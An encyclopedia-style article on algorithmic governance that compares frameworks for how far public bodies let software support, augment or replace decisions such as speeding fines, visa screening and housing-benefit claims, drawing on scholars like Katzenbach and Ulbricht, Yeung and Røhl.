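# Algorithmic Governance: When Algorithms Support, Augment or Replace Public Decisions

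## Public decisions and the algorithms used in them

Algorithmic governance is the use of algorithms by public bodies to inform or make decisions. Some scholars use the term far more widely, for any ordering of social life by algorithms, including search engines and news feeds. A public decision is one in which an authority or a court settles what a particular person or firm may have, must do or must bear, such as a decision on housing benefit, a visa, bail or a tax bill. Public bodies have used computers in this work for decades, at first mostly to store files and do calculations, and later to sort and score applicants and, in some cases, decide their claims outright. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions*, compared eleven legal systems and found that most have no statutory definition of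 an automated administrative decision, although the phrase "automated decision-making" appears in nearly all of them.

### The steps of a decision

When someone claims housing benefit, the office gathers facts about who lives at the address, what they earn and what the rent is. It then applies a rule to those facts or, if no rule settles the matter, makes a prediction, such as how likely the claim is to be false. Someone decides whether to pay, refuse or investigate first. The office gives reasons for the decision and carries it out, and if the claimant objects, someone hears an appeal.

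A public body can automate any one of these steps and leave the rest to its staff. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, drew on Derya Ozkul's survey of the technology used in European migration and asylum offices and concluded that automation there mostly divides the process into segments without removing people from it.

Her cases span the whole chain. At the fact-finding end, the EU's Visa Information System compares applicants' fingerprints with those already on file. For prediction, the British Home Office has since 2019 used a system that sorts couples who register to marry into green and red, to look for sham marriages. After a red result, officials themselves conducted interviews, visited homes or imposed a delay of up to seventy days.

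Software can also decide the outcome, sometimes only for certain applicants. Under the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who don't need a visa, the system automatically issues an authorisation if its database checks and risk rules produce no hits. If there is a hit, an official in a member state decides, so only officials can refuse applications. Norway's immigration directorate takes a similar approach to family immigration and citizenship, with software granting straightforward applications and caseworkers handling the rest.

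Giving reasons and carrying out the decision are technically easy to automate. A program can fill in a letter, look up an address and transfer money. But the letter can explain a refusal only if somebody can establish what the refusal was based on. De Bellis (2026), in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, finds a general trend across the legal systems she compares towards a wider duty to give reasons as automation increases. Palmiotto reports that a Dutch system sorts appeals to determine which lawyer will work on each.

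Algorithms can also choose who handles a case, a step that is easy to overlook because it looks like routine administration. By March 2023, the UK had received more than 7.2 million applications from European residents who wanted to stay after Brexit. Software graded the applications by complexity and assigned the harder ones to more senior caseworkers, who decided them.

### Rules that people write and rules that come from data

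An algorithm is a finite sequence of instructions that turns an input into an output. In public decisions, the source of those instructions matters a good deal.

In a rule-based system, people write the decision rules in code. For a flat-rate child benefit, the rule might be that if the child is under eighteen and lives with the claimant, the claimant receives a fixed sum each month. Anyone who can read the code can trace a refusal to the condition that the claimant didn't meet. Vague statutes are harder to code. If a statute grants a supplement for "reasonable" childcare costs, the programmer has to define "reasonable" before the first claim arrives, and a bad definition will affect every claim in the same way.

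Data-driven systems get their rules from past cases. In welfare benefits, the usual example is fraud detection, because nobody can write down in advance what a fraudulent claim looks like. A rule that flags everyone who shares an address with a high earner would catch many honest households and miss most of the fraud. So developers collect past claims, each labelled by whether the office found fraud, and run a program that searches for combinations of features associated with that label. The program then scores each new claim by how closely it resembles the claims labelled fraudulent.

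That score is a probability, so some honest claimants will get a high one. Because it rests on correlation, a feature can raise the score without having anything to do with why people cheat. The labels record only the fraud that investigators found. If they spent years looking mainly at one group, the model will have learned partly from where they looked. With some kinds of model, even the developers can't retrace how it produced a particular score.

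Real systems often combine data-driven scores with written rules. A department might use a model to score claims, then apply a rule that sends every claim above a threshold chosen by a person, such as 0.8, to an investigator.

Both examples are narrow systems, built for one task, unlike general-purpose systems such as language models, which can both summarise files and draft letters. Narrow systems that are data-driven are commonly called "narrow AI". Whether rule-based systems count as AI is disputed, and the EU's AI Act excludes software that only executes rules written by people.

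### One speeding fine, three systems

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha uses an example to distinguish the roles such systems can play. In it, an authority wants to fine drivers who exceed the 120 km/h speed limit on Belgian motorways.

In the first version, a sensor only measures the speed of each car. An officer compares the speed with the limit and decides whether to fine the driver. In the second, the software also makes the comparison and recommends a fine, which the officer approves or declines. In the third, the software issues the fine. It could also look up the driver's address and send the notice without anyone at the authority knowing about the driver.

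The first two versions are decision support, in which the system supplies information, a score or a recommendation and an official makes the decision. Smuha uses a separate name for recommendation systems. The distinction is useful because an officer with only a speed reading still has to reach a conclusion, while one with a recommendation already has a conclusion in front of her and must find grounds to depart from it (an override). The third version is decision replacement, or full automation, because the output takes effect without an official deciding the case.

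The third version closely matches a definition in Spanish law. According to Ferrari Zumbini, a 2015 statute defines automated administrative action as an act that a public body performs entirely by electronic means, with no civil servant directly involved. By contrast, Italy's AI law of September 2025 allows public bodies to use AI only to support their work. The power to decide remains with a person, who is solely responsible for the decision.

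The three versions differ little for most drivers. Someone who passes a working sensor at 150 km/h gets the same fine in all of them. The difference shows up with an ambulance driver, or a car whose recorded speed is impossible for that model, where an officer who looks at the file might stop the fine. But even in the first version, the officer sees only the sensor's data. If the sensor reads 10 km/h too high, she will unknowingly fine the wrong people.

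### Augmentation

Calling decision support "augmentation" implies that the official and the system together decide better than either would alone. Ordinary support may aim only to save time or money. The British sorting of residence applications, for example, would have served its purpose if it had sped up processing without improving decisions. The claim that augmentation improves decisions may be false, and testing it requires comparing how well the official does alone, the system does alone, and the two do together.

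Designers often state what a tool is meant to do without comparing decisions made with and without it. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) presents software for planning offices that is meant to augment professional judgment, not replace it. The planner remains the primary actor, and the software assists. This division of roles leaves open whether planners make better decisions with the tool or only faster ones.

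The term "augmentation" is sometimes used for a different promise. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, write that automation lets civil servants concentrate on atypical cases and on tasks that call for judgement and empathy, so that their job becomes more like that of a "process manager". This divides the cases between software and officials. It may well improve the handling of atypical cases, but the software settles the routine ones alone, so it does not augment an official's work on them.

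Algorithms can also shape the official's own judgement. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish complementary from hybrid intelligence by asking whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgement by other means. A judge who weighs an offender's risk score alongside her own legal reasoning and impressions of the case could have, while a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay could not. Most public decisions resemble the judge's. But the distinction is one of degree, as their example of an analyst whose intuitions have adapted to a predictive model over years of use shows. Such an official still forms her own view of each case, but her sense of what matters comes partly from the model.

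### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the literature uses the metaphor of a loop to describe the person's position. A human *in* the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect. A human *on* the loop can watch and intervene, but decisions take effect without her approval. When the human is *out* of the loop, nobody takes part in individual cases.

Baum and Laux distinguish the first two by a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process runs to its end by default but she can stop it or change the result. Suppose the speeding software holds each fine for 24 hours and then sends it unless an officer objects. Under the causal test, this differs in kind from a system in which she has to click "approve", because it would keep issuing fines if she fell ill, while the approval system would stop.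 Scales that rank automation by degree treat the difference as a small step.

The test also applies to some less obvious arrangements. An officer who reviews fines at the end of each month can't prevent them, but she can have the software corrected for the future, so Baum and Laux count her as on the loop, with a delay. They even count someone who sets the limits in advance, for example by telling the system to ignore speeds under 126 km/h, provided that she can check how the system behaves and revise the figure. This seems too broad, because no person has any part in the case of a driver fined at 127 km/h, and most people would call that out of the loop.

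The test also does not measure how much attention the person pays. An officer who approves four hundred fines an hour without reading them is in the loop, because no fine goes out without her click. The legal test of meaningful human involvement concerns whether the law should treat her as having decided anything.

Some authors would drop the loop metaphor. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces it to control engineering, where a sensor feeds an actuator, the effect returns to the sensor, and an operator can join that circuit. Decision systems have no such return path. Information comes in from many places, and nobody expects the outcome to flow back to each of them. For example, a fine goes to the driver, and the sensor keeps working as before. This is a fair criticism of the loop image, but it applies less to the gate and the switch, which need no circuit. A more practical problem is that authors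 use the same terms for different things. In *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning*, "human in the loop" means that the AI works autonomously and passes exceptions and doubtful cases to a person. By the causal test, that person is a gate for those cases and has no role in the others.

### Discretion

Discretion is the freedom the law leaves a decision-maker to choose between lawful outcomes, and the amount varies enormously. Belgian parents receive a standard sum for each child, whatever they earn. An official has a little discretion over which documents count as proof that the child exists, but almost none once that is established. Another Belgian rule lets a migrant apply for a residence permit from inside the country if "exceptional circumstances" justify it. The statute doesn't list these circumstances, so the immigration office has to decide what qualifies, and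 a different government might decide differently.

Some legislators limit full automation to decisions that involve no discretion. Since 2017, German law has allowed a fully automated administrative act only where another legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of assessment; partly automated acts were lawful long before that. Ferrari Zumbini notes that the Spanish region of Aragon prohibits automated acts wherever the decision calls for subjective criteria. The limit makes sense because a system that replaces an official needs a way to settle each case before it arises, and discretion exists for cases that the legislator couldn't settle in advance.

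### Where support ends, and whether it matters

Two questions divide the field, and the first is when an algorithm stops merely supporting a decision. From 2015 to 2020 the British Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and the level determined how closely officials examined each application. When two civil society organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office answered that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". This was literally true, since an official made every decision, but Palmiotto points out that officials refused applicants of certain nationalities more often and took longer over their applications. The refusal rates alone don't prove that the tool caused the refusals. However, it led officials to examine some groups more closely, and closer examination will turn up more grounds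 for refusal. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case and rule on this defence.

The second question is whether it matters if a system takes the decision itself. In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, which brought down the government in 2021, the risk-assessment system did not take the decisions. According to Palmiotto, thousands of families nonetheless went into debt, and the authorities took more than a thousand children into care. ETIAS, by contrast, takes the decision itself whenever it lets a traveller in without an official's involvement, but that traveller is unlikely to object. Such cases suggest that the harm depends on what an authority does with a system's output, whoever formally decides. Defenders of human decision-making reply that a person owes the citizen something when the decision is made, even if software would have reached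 the same result.

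## The view that an algorithm governs whether or not it decides

On the widest definition of algorithmic governance, the Home Office's visa tool governed because it steered officials' scrutiny by rule, regardless of who signed the refusals. The Home Office's defence that the tool decided nothing therefore doesn't show that it didn't govern. Latzer and Just (2020), in *Governance by and of Algorithms on the Internet*, group the possibilities together, writing that algorithms are increasingly "influencing, aiding, or replacing" human decision-making.

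### Where the term came from

Katzenbach and Ulbricht (2019), in *Algorithmic governance*, trace the idea that algorithms govern as far back as Socrates' worries about writing. They name "code is law" as its direct predecessor. This was a slogan of the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who counted software among four things that regulate behaviour, alongside law, markets and social norms. For example, a benefits website with no field for a second address keeps people from declaring one as surely as a written rule would, and nobody has to enforce it.

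Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns wrote about *gouvernance algorithmique* in 2009. In 2013 Müller-Birn, Dobusch and Herbsleb were the first to define "algorithmic governance" in detail, as a way of coordinating people that they contrasted with "social governance". The American publisher Tim O'Reilly introduced the term "algorithmic regulation" the same year to praise the efficiency of spaces that govern themselves automatically. The critic Evgeny Morozov objected in 2014 that handing contested issues to technical solutions takes them out of politics. His objection would apply even if an official signed every decision. For example, how many honest families a city may wrongly suspect in order to catch one fraud is a political question, but in a scoring system it becomes a threshold that somebody sets.

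Katzenbach and Ulbricht accept the complaint only in part. Programmers have to spell out assumptions that an office could previously leave vague, and once the code is public, opponents can attack those assumptions, as happened with the scoring of unemployed people in Austria and Poland. But Katzenbach and Ulbricht suspect that this scrutiny won't last, because people stop noticing infrastructure once it is in place.

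A rival word, "algocracy", goes back to the sociologist A. Aneesh. Gritsenko and Wood (2022), in an article also titled *Algorithmic governance*, describe his study of programmers in India who worked for the American software industry. Aneesh found that program code organised their work more than any managerial hierarchy did. The philosopher John Danaher later used the word to describe a threat to legitimate government.

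### A definition without a decision in it

Katzenbach and Ulbricht define algorithmic governance as a way of ordering social life in which people and organisations coordinate by following rules, and which makes use of "particularly complex computer-based epistemic procedures", or ways of finding things out by computer. They add that what counts as complex depends on the context, and that a program needn't learn or use large amounts of data to qualify.

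The condition about rules excludes purely occasional ordering, because people can coordinate only if their situation is stable enough for them to form expectations. A caseworker who looks up an applicant online once is not governing by algorithm. But if her office scores every applicant, and everyone there knows a red score means a home visit, colleagues plan their weeks around the scores and applicants may start to plan around them too.

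The definition contains neither the word "decision" nor the word "state", and the omission of "state" is deliberate. Katzenbach and Ulbricht prefer "governance" to "regulation" because they use "regulation" to mean something intentional and aimed at a goal, whereas governance also covers coordination that nobody intended and doesn't assume a government at the centre. Suppose a benefit office scores claims simply to save its investigators' time, and honest claimants stop taking in lodgers because they hear that shared addresses attract visits. A definition based on the regulator's purpose would treat this unintended result as a side effect, but under Katzenbach and Ulbricht's definition it can be part of how the system governs.

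### Four types of system

Katzenbach and Ulbricht consider who decides when they evaluate such systems, though not when they define them. They sort the systems into four types by degree of automation and transparency.

| | A person executes or approves the decision | The system executes the decision unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| High transparency | Autonomy-friendly | Licensed |
| Low transparency | Trust-based | Out-of-control |

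They chose transparency because the public can examine and change a system's norms only if those norms are visible. They chose automation because, in their view, the legitimacy of governance depends on a human decision-maker who answers for the result both as a professional, such as a judge or doctor, and as a moral agent. So someone can hold that an algorithm governs even before it replaces the official, and still think that replacing the official is a serious matter.

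The four are ideal types in Max Weber's sense, deliberately pure cases for comparison with real ones, and Katzenbach and Ulbricht admit that the two columns divide what is actually a gradual scale. The labels also imply a little too much. "Licensed" suggests that somebody gave permission, but a claimant who can read all the code used to refuse her claim may have had no say in whether the office should use it.

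### Yeung's eight forms

In *Algorithmic regulation* (2018), the legal scholar Karen Yeung starts from the regulator's purpose. She defines algorithmic regulation as decision-making systems that regulate an area of activity in order to manage risk or alter behaviour. These systems continually produce knowledge from data that the regulated environment gives off, and use that knowledge to refine their own operation, or prompt someone else to refine it, in pursuit of a preset goal.

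The model is cybernetic, with stages that correspond to a thermostat's set temperature, sensor and boiler switch. Yeung identifies two options at each stage. The standard of behaviour can be fixed or adaptive. The system can monitor people through historic data or through predictions it infers about them. It can execute its response automatically or recommend one to a person. These options combine into eight forms, and an authority could, in principle, use any of them to control speed on a motorway.

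| Standard and information | Automatic execution | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit, recorded speeds | Fines every car that exceeded 120 km/h | Proposes those fines to an officer |
| Fixed limit, predicted speeds | Slows cars likely to exceed 120 km/h | Suggests which of those cars a patrol should watch |
| Adaptive limit, recorded speeds | Fines every car that exceeded the limit of the moment | Proposes those fines to an officer |
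| Adaptive limit, predicted speeds | Slows cars likely to exceed the limit of the moment | Suggests which of those cars a patrol should watch |

Whether an algorithm decides or recommends is only one of the three choices, and it may not be the one that matters most to a driver. Someone fined for breaking a speed limit that changed a minute earlier has a grievance whether or not an officer approved the fine, and someone followed by a patrol because of a prediction hasn't done anything yet.

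Yeung's concept is narrower than Katzenbach and Ulbricht's because it requires a goal and a steady flow of data from the people or things being regulated. A tool that only makes recommendations can fit this concept. A program that pays flat-rate child benefit hardly fits, because it decides thousands of cases on its own but doesn't monitor or refine anything.

### A policing system in both schemes

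Predictive policing software combines data to estimate the risk of crimes such as burglary or car theft for particular people or areas. The police then typically send more patrols to an area, watch a suspect or warn a likely victim. In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, the police developed their own software, which is not public.

In Katzenbach and Ulbricht's scheme, this system is autonomy-friendly for the police, who know how their software works and decide what to do with its output. It is trust-based for residents, who can't inspect it and have to trust both the software and the officers. In 2019 Katzenbach and Ulbricht knew of no predictive policing system whose data and code were open to the public, so most of the field was trust-based. Police forces usually answer that openness would let criminals game the software, but secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding out whether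 the software works or whom it harms.

Two of Yeung's three choices are easy to apply here, since the software predicts and recommends. The third, whether the standard is fixed or changes, depends on whose behaviour the software regulates, and Katzenbach and Ulbricht point out that it can be aimed at citizens or at police officers. The standard is fixed for a would-be burglar, because burglary is illegal whatever the forecast, but it changes with every update for an officer who is supposed to patrol wherever the forecast points. The same program thus takes two of the eight forms, and in the second it regulates the people who officially make the decisions.

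This is also why Katzenbach and Ulbricht think a recommender can become another type of system. They cite research by Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher in which officers complained that they had too little discretion over where to patrol, and Sarah Brayne's work on American policing for the concern that officers may not be able to overrule a recommendation. An officer may lack the time or information, or may fear the blame if a burglary follows. If she can't realistically depart from the recommendation, the system belongs in the automated column even though she still gives the order. Its type within that column depends on transparency. The North Rhine-Westphalian software, with its code unchanged, would then be licensed from the police's perspective and out-of-control from the public's.

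The argument is sound, but complaints and concerns don't establish how often the slide happens, which depends on how often officials override their systems. In Katzenbach and Ulbricht's other example, the operators themselves seem to have chosen the slide. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft share a database of known terrorist images and videos, and in 2016 Facebook announced that a match would not lead to automatic removal. After the Christchurch shooting in 2019, platforms appeared to be blocking certain matches without involving a moderator.

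### Speed cameras and other designed rules

The two schemes classify systems, whereas Gritsenko and Wood ask how algorithms affect existing ways of governing. They take three modes of governance from the political scientist Jan Kooiman. In hierarchical governance, an authority makes rules and others obey them. In self-governance, a profession or industry regulates itself. In co-governance, the parties cooperate towards a common purpose and rely on trust.

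Gritsenko and Wood compare the modes by when their rules arise and how much commitment they need. Rules can exist before people act or emerge from their dealings with each other. Commitment means the time and resources that those who govern must keep putting in. A traffic police force has its rules in advance and needs a lot of commitment, because officers have to stand by the road. A speed bump also imposes its rule in advance but needs almost no commitment. The physicist Arthur Holly Compton designed bumps in 1953 to slow traffic near Washington University in St. Louis, and drivers slowed down to save their cars. Gritsenko and Wood call this design-based governance and argue that algorithms move all three older modes towards it.

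Gritsenko and Wood use speeding as their example of hierarchical governance. They rely on a 2008 study for the European Commission, which found that enforcement in Britain and Cyprus had become largely automated. The British system sent a fixed penalty notice to the vehicle's registered keeper, and a court became involved only if someone contested it. Cases that traffic police brought themselves went through the courts. Gritsenko and Wood compare the notice to an invoice because it puts efficient payment ahead of disciplining the driver. No officer stops the driver to ask for an explanation. On this account, much of the change happens whether or not an officer approves each fine. But some of it comes from the legislature, which has to create the fixed penalty. The same camera would have changed less in a country that sent every speeding case to court.

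The paper's example of self-governance is the handling of disinformation. Facebook and Twitter used to investigate accounts after other users had reported them. From about 2015, the companies built rules into their software, which removes posts or attaches warnings without waiting for a report. The example of co-governance is everyday sharing, such as a lift from a colleague or a bed at a friend's house. Uber matches strangers and sets the price, and a star rating serves as a reputation.

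The changes aren't equally large. The police already had rules set in advance, so automation mainly reduces the effort of enforcing them. Self-governance already needed little commitment, so mainly its rules change. Co-governance changes in both respects, and Gritsenko and Wood consider its transformation the most radical. As support, they can cite sharing sites such as Freegle and MamaBake, which let people find and message each other without an algorithm in between and have kept the older habits of cooperation. This suggests that the algorithms matter, not only the move online. Still, Gritsenko and Wood chose their three cases to illustrate a theory, so the cases can't show how common the pattern is. They also say that a separate algorithmic mode of governance does not exist yet, and propose it as a concept for studying where the other modes may be heading.

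Gritsenko and Wood argue that even systems that learn fix their rules in advance. They draw on the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who point out that a person can revise her criteria while still thinking about a strange case, whereas a learning system revises its own only after feedback or new training data. The system therefore applies its old rule to the first strange case. This describes a fraud score well, but it is less accurate for a language model that can consider an unfamiliar argument in the file it is given.

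### A blocked video and a refused pension

One objection to this view is that it covers too much. YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with a register of copyrighted works and, without routine human intervention, blocks a match, lets it stand or sends the income to the rightsholder. A pension office's software might refuse claims in the same way, using criteria that are partly secret. Under Katzenbach and Ulbricht's definition, both are algorithmic governance, and both could count as out-of-control systems.

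Yet the pensioner can't take her years of contributions to a competing state. The refusal has legal force, and in most legal systems the office must give her reasons and a way to appeal. The uploader may lose real income, but her dispute is with a company whose terms she accepted. A concept that treats the two cases as the same leaves out the facts a court would consider first.

Ulbricht and Yeung (2021) provide material for a reply in *Algorithmic regulation*, a review of the work that Yeung's concept had prompted. Lena Ulbricht had argued for "governance" two years earlier. Here she and Yeung keep "regulation", partly because the systems in use tend to impose rules on people unilaterally, though they see no clear difference between the terms and don't ask other scholars to choose. They call the concept a "skeleton" to which other disciplines add flesh. Because it is general, a lawyer and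 a sociologist can use it to compare findings on different systems. Ulbricht and Yeung don't consider it a defect that studying a particular system requires further concepts.

They also distinguish the state from other operators. They ask whether public bodies can meet the stricter demands of legitimacy that come with a monopoly on lawful coercion, especially as governments increasingly rely on private firms for digital services. They thus use the concept to investigate how the pension office differs from YouTube, although the concept itself doesn't include that difference.

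Their review also cites a study that seems to support a stronger reply. Rocco Bellanova and Marieke de Goede studied a programme that tracks terrorist finance using data from SWIFT, the company that carries payment messages between banks. Security agencies get quick access to this commercial data without a judge's involvement, and the system flags people for officials to examine. A concept limited to what public authorities decide would cover only what happens after a private firm has collected and structured the data. The pension office may well buy its software from a private firm, too.

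Ulbricht and Yeung acknowledge that Yeung never said what counts as a decision, a gap the same study exposes. A risk flag falls between her two options of recommending and executing. It identifies someone for the official to examine and leaves open what to do with them, but the person flagged already experiences the extra scrutiny as unwelcome and worrying, rather like a penalty. The British visa tool worked in much the same way. Ulbricht and Yeung do class two United Nations platforms that map haze and cyclones in real time as algorithmic surveillance, because the platforms neither recommend nor decide anything, even though the designers' choices determine what users of the maps see.

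This is convincing as a defence of a research concept, and the visa tool is a good example of something a narrower concept could miss. The wide definition is much less useful to a legislature. A haze map and a red flag on a visa application can both influence an official, but hardly anyone would demand a right of appeal against the map. A statute that gave people rights against algorithmic governance would have to specify how much influence triggers those rights, and the wide definition provides no threshold.

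## The view that automation is a matter of degree

Many scholars of public administration treat support and replacement as two ends of a scale, with officials and systems sharing the authority to decide in varying proportions between them. On this view, whether the British visa tool "decided" anything is the wrong question, because a tool can take over part of a decision without taking over all of it. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), an introductory guide, describes degrees of automation as "a spectrum rather than a binary concept". Røhl (2022), in *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration*, sees growing agreement on this among academics.

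### Four functions, each with its own level

The idea comes from engineering. Thomas Sheridan, who spent decades studying how people work with automated machines, proposed ten degrees of automation that applied to any technology. He and two colleagues later added a second dimension. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They distinguished four functions, all of which exist in a benefit office:

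- Information acquisition means collecting and recording data, such as a claimant's wages from the tax authority.
- Information analysis means organising the data for the official, for example by marking that a household's income is above the limit. It doesn't include a recommendation.
- Decision and action selection means choosing between options, such as paying and refusing.
- Action implementation means carrying out the choice, for example by transferring the money.

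Each function has its own level of automation, from none to full. For example, a system might narrow the options down to a few and let the operator choose between them. At a higher level, it might choose an option itself and carry it out after a fixed time unless the operator intervenes.

The second dimension matters because a single number may not show which tasks are automated. Suppose that in one office, software fetches every document and prints every payment order, but officials decide each claim. In another, officials interview claimants and type in the answers, and software then grants or refuses the claim. Both offices are roughly half automated, but software makes the decisions only in the second.

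Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. An official whose software fetches wage records still decides the claim, but she no longer phones employers, so she no longer hears when a claimant's hours are about to fall.

Researchers disagree about whether such a model can guide design. In a reply to another researcher's comments on levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning drew on twenty years of realistic simulator studies in which people controlled complex industrial processes. They reported that models from their field had been of little use in predicting how well people performed. Running an industrial plant is very different from assessing claims, so this doesn't prove that the levels would fail in a benefit office. But it is a good reason not to use a system's place on the scale to predict how good the decisions will be.

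### Six ways to share a decision

Røhl, a Danish researcher who had worked in government for more than fifteen years, presents his scale only as a tool for describing how offices use technology. He does not recommend a level of automation or assume that all offices will end up fully automated. KOMBIT, a publicly owned IT company, partly financed his research.

Røhl criticized most studies for using only three categories. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, for example, distinguished in 2002 between street-level bureaucracy, where officials decide with little technology, screen-level bureaucracy, where they decide with a computer's help, and system-level bureaucracy, where the computer decides. The middle category is very wide, covering both a program that displays a payslip and one that recommends refusing a claim. Røhl divides it into three types and full automation into two. Like Katzenbach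 and Ulbricht's four types, his are ideal types, which real systems rarely match exactly.

| Type | Who collects the facts | Who proposes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Minimal automation | The official, with simple tools such as word processing | The official | The official |
| B. Acquisition and presentation of data | The system collects some or all of them, and the official adds what is missing | The official | The official |
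| C. Suggested procedural steps | As in B | The system proposes the next step, but no outcome | The official |
| D. Supported decisions | As in B | The system proposes one decision or a short list | The official |
| E. Automated decisions | The system | Nobody, because the system goes straight to a decision | The system, by fixed and explicit rules |
| F. Autonomous decisions | The system | Nobody, for the same reason | The system, by implicit patterns that can change as it learns |

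The last column shows who makes the final decision. But Røhl considers authority shared in types B, C and D, because he measures it by how much the system's output determines the result.

### One housing-benefit claim

Suppose a city pays housing benefit to households that earn less than €2,000 a month. A woman who earns €1,600 applies. Her adult son, who earns €1,300, has lost his flat and registered at her address while he looks for another. She qualifies if he is a guest, but if he belongs to her household, its income is €2,900 and she gets nothing.

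Under type A, an official asks the woman for her payslips and the names of everyone at the address. He phones to ask about the son, concludes that the son is a guest and grants the claim. He uses a computer only to type the letter.

Under type B, software retrieves the entries from the population register and the wage records. The official's screen shows two adults and an income of €2,900. He can still phone, and the software doesn't recommend a refusal, but he now starts from a total that already includes the son.

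Under type C, the software also flags that the second adult registered only recently, and suggests asking the woman for a statement about her household. The official decides whether to ask and how to interpret her answer. Røhl's real example is DUBU, a Danish child-protection system. It shows caseworkers selected data and guides them through the steps of an assessment, but it doesn't suggest what to do for the child.

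Under type D, the software recommends refusal because €2,900 is over the limit. The official can override it, but he has to find a reason first. The American disability-benefit systems QDD and Insight come close to this type. They identify claims that look easy to grant, and an official reviews the suggestion and may approve it. A wrong suggestion from these systems costs the public money, whereas the woman could lose the flat because of one.

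Under type E, the software refuses the claim overnight. Somebody decided earlier that everyone registered at an address belongs to the household, and the software applies that rule to every family. The woman can at least find out which rule she failed and argue on appeal that her son is a guest.

Under type F, the system has found patterns in past claims and keeps adjusting them as new claims arrive. It might refuse her because most two-income households don't qualify, or pay her because sons who register late usually move out again. The office may be unable to tell which pattern decided her claim. Røhl notes that this opacity is hard to reconcile with the duty to give reasons, which is widespread in Western administrative law. He leaves open whether type F will become common.

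The example also shows why some decisions are harder to automate further. Røhl uses Herbert Simon's distinction between structured decisions, which are routine and have known solutions, and unstructured ones, which have no obvious solution. He expects types E and F mainly for highly structured decisions. Comparing €2,900 with €2,000 is completely structured, but deciding whether a son on the sofa belongs to the household is less so. As with "reasonable" childcare costs, somebody has to define "household" before a program can decide.

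### Where the steps are uneven

Of the steps between the six types, the one from C to D matters most in law, because many of an authority's duties, including the duty to give reasons, apply to the final decision. Røhl therefore separates software that proposes a procedure from software that proposes an outcome.

On his scale, the visa tool was closest to type C, because it guided officials' scrutiny without recommending an outcome. The Home Office argued, in effect, that the tool was type C and not type D. That was correct, but type C is still a form of shared authority, so the scale does not support the further claim that the tool played no part in the decisions. Suggesting a step can also do harm, even when the software recommends no outcome. If the housing software proposes three extra documents for every household with a recently registered adult, some of these families will give up before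 anyone decides their claim.

The step from type E to type F is a different kind of change. It changes how the software reaches its result, not how much authority the official has, since he has no say in either type. Røhl says that his types describe the use of technology and not the technology itself, but E and F differ in the technology. The definitions also combine two properties that don't always occur together. A type E system is both fixed and explicit, while a type F system is changing and implicit. If an office trains a complex model once and then freezes it, the model is fixed, but nobody can read its rules. It fits neither definition, although for a claimant who wants reasons it is much closer to F.

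Røhl's scale leaves out the human on the loop, which Sheridan's engineering scale included. Røhl omits it because he found no examples in administrative decisions. That is a fair choice for a scale meant to describe existing practice, but an office could introduce such a system at any time.

### Support or replace

The political scientists König and Wenzelburger (2026) use a simpler division based on the system's role. They see promise in algorithmic decision-making because it can "support or replace" human decision-making, which they attribute to its being better at specific cognitive tasks. They consider politics as well as administration, and mention calls to replace politicians with machines.

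Two roles are easier to remember than six types, and they are enough for some purposes. A voter who wants to know whether a machine will take decisions from her council hardly needs to distinguish B from C. But the answer depends on the task. In the housing office, software that adds up wages has replaced the official at arithmetic, but under type B it only supports him in deciding the claim. Assigning a role to each task leads back to the engineers' model, in which each function has its own level. If the claim as a whole gets a single role, B, C and D are grouped together again, which was the problem Røhl set out to solve.

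Wenzelburger and König have also written about legitimacy, which neither division captures. According to a university notice, *New article on the legitimacy gap of algorithmic decision-making*, they argue that systems expected to improve front-line decisions also bring opacity, unfairness and trade-offs between values, and that involving stakeholders can help close the resulting legitimacy gap. For example, tenants could help choose the household rule before the city builds anything. This could make a type E system more legitimate without moving it on the scale, because the scale measures only how the official and the software divide the work on a case.

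Högberg (2023) reports in *Big data*, an encyclopedia entry on automated decision-making in public policy, that some authors take this point further. They argue that automation is possible only after people have made the decisions by agreeing on the requirements and setting the parameters. On this view, the city decided the woman's claim when it adopted the registration rule, and the software merely carried out the decision. This describes type E well but is less convincing for type F, where people choose the data and the method but may never have considered anything like the resulting rule.

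### One system at several points

The same system can handle different cases with different degrees of automation. Røhl cites a study of Swedish driving permits by Annika Andersson, Karin Hedström and Elin Wihlborg, in which staff handled 5% of cases manually, staff and software together handled 41%, and software alone handled 54%. He classifies the manual cases as type B, the shared ones as C or D, and the fully automated ones as E. Calling the whole system "semi-automated" would be wrong for more than half of the applicants.

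The degree of automation can also depend on the official. Røhl draws on Verena Bader and Stephan Kaiser's study of a commercial call centre, where staff using the same AI tool showed both high and low involvement. He therefore classifies systems by how people use them, whatever their designers intended. When large caseloads lead officials to approve everything unread, type D becomes type E, much as a recommender can become an automated system in Katzenbach and Ulbricht's scheme. An official who must finish ninety housing claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has five minutes for each, which may not leave time for a phone call about a son.

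This makes the scale more accurate but harder to use. A manual can show whether software recommends or decides, but somebody has to watch officials work to find out whether they assess the recommendations. The answer may differ between offices or change after staff cuts. Approval records are little help, because an official who agrees with every recommendation after careful thought leaves much the same record as one who never reads a file.

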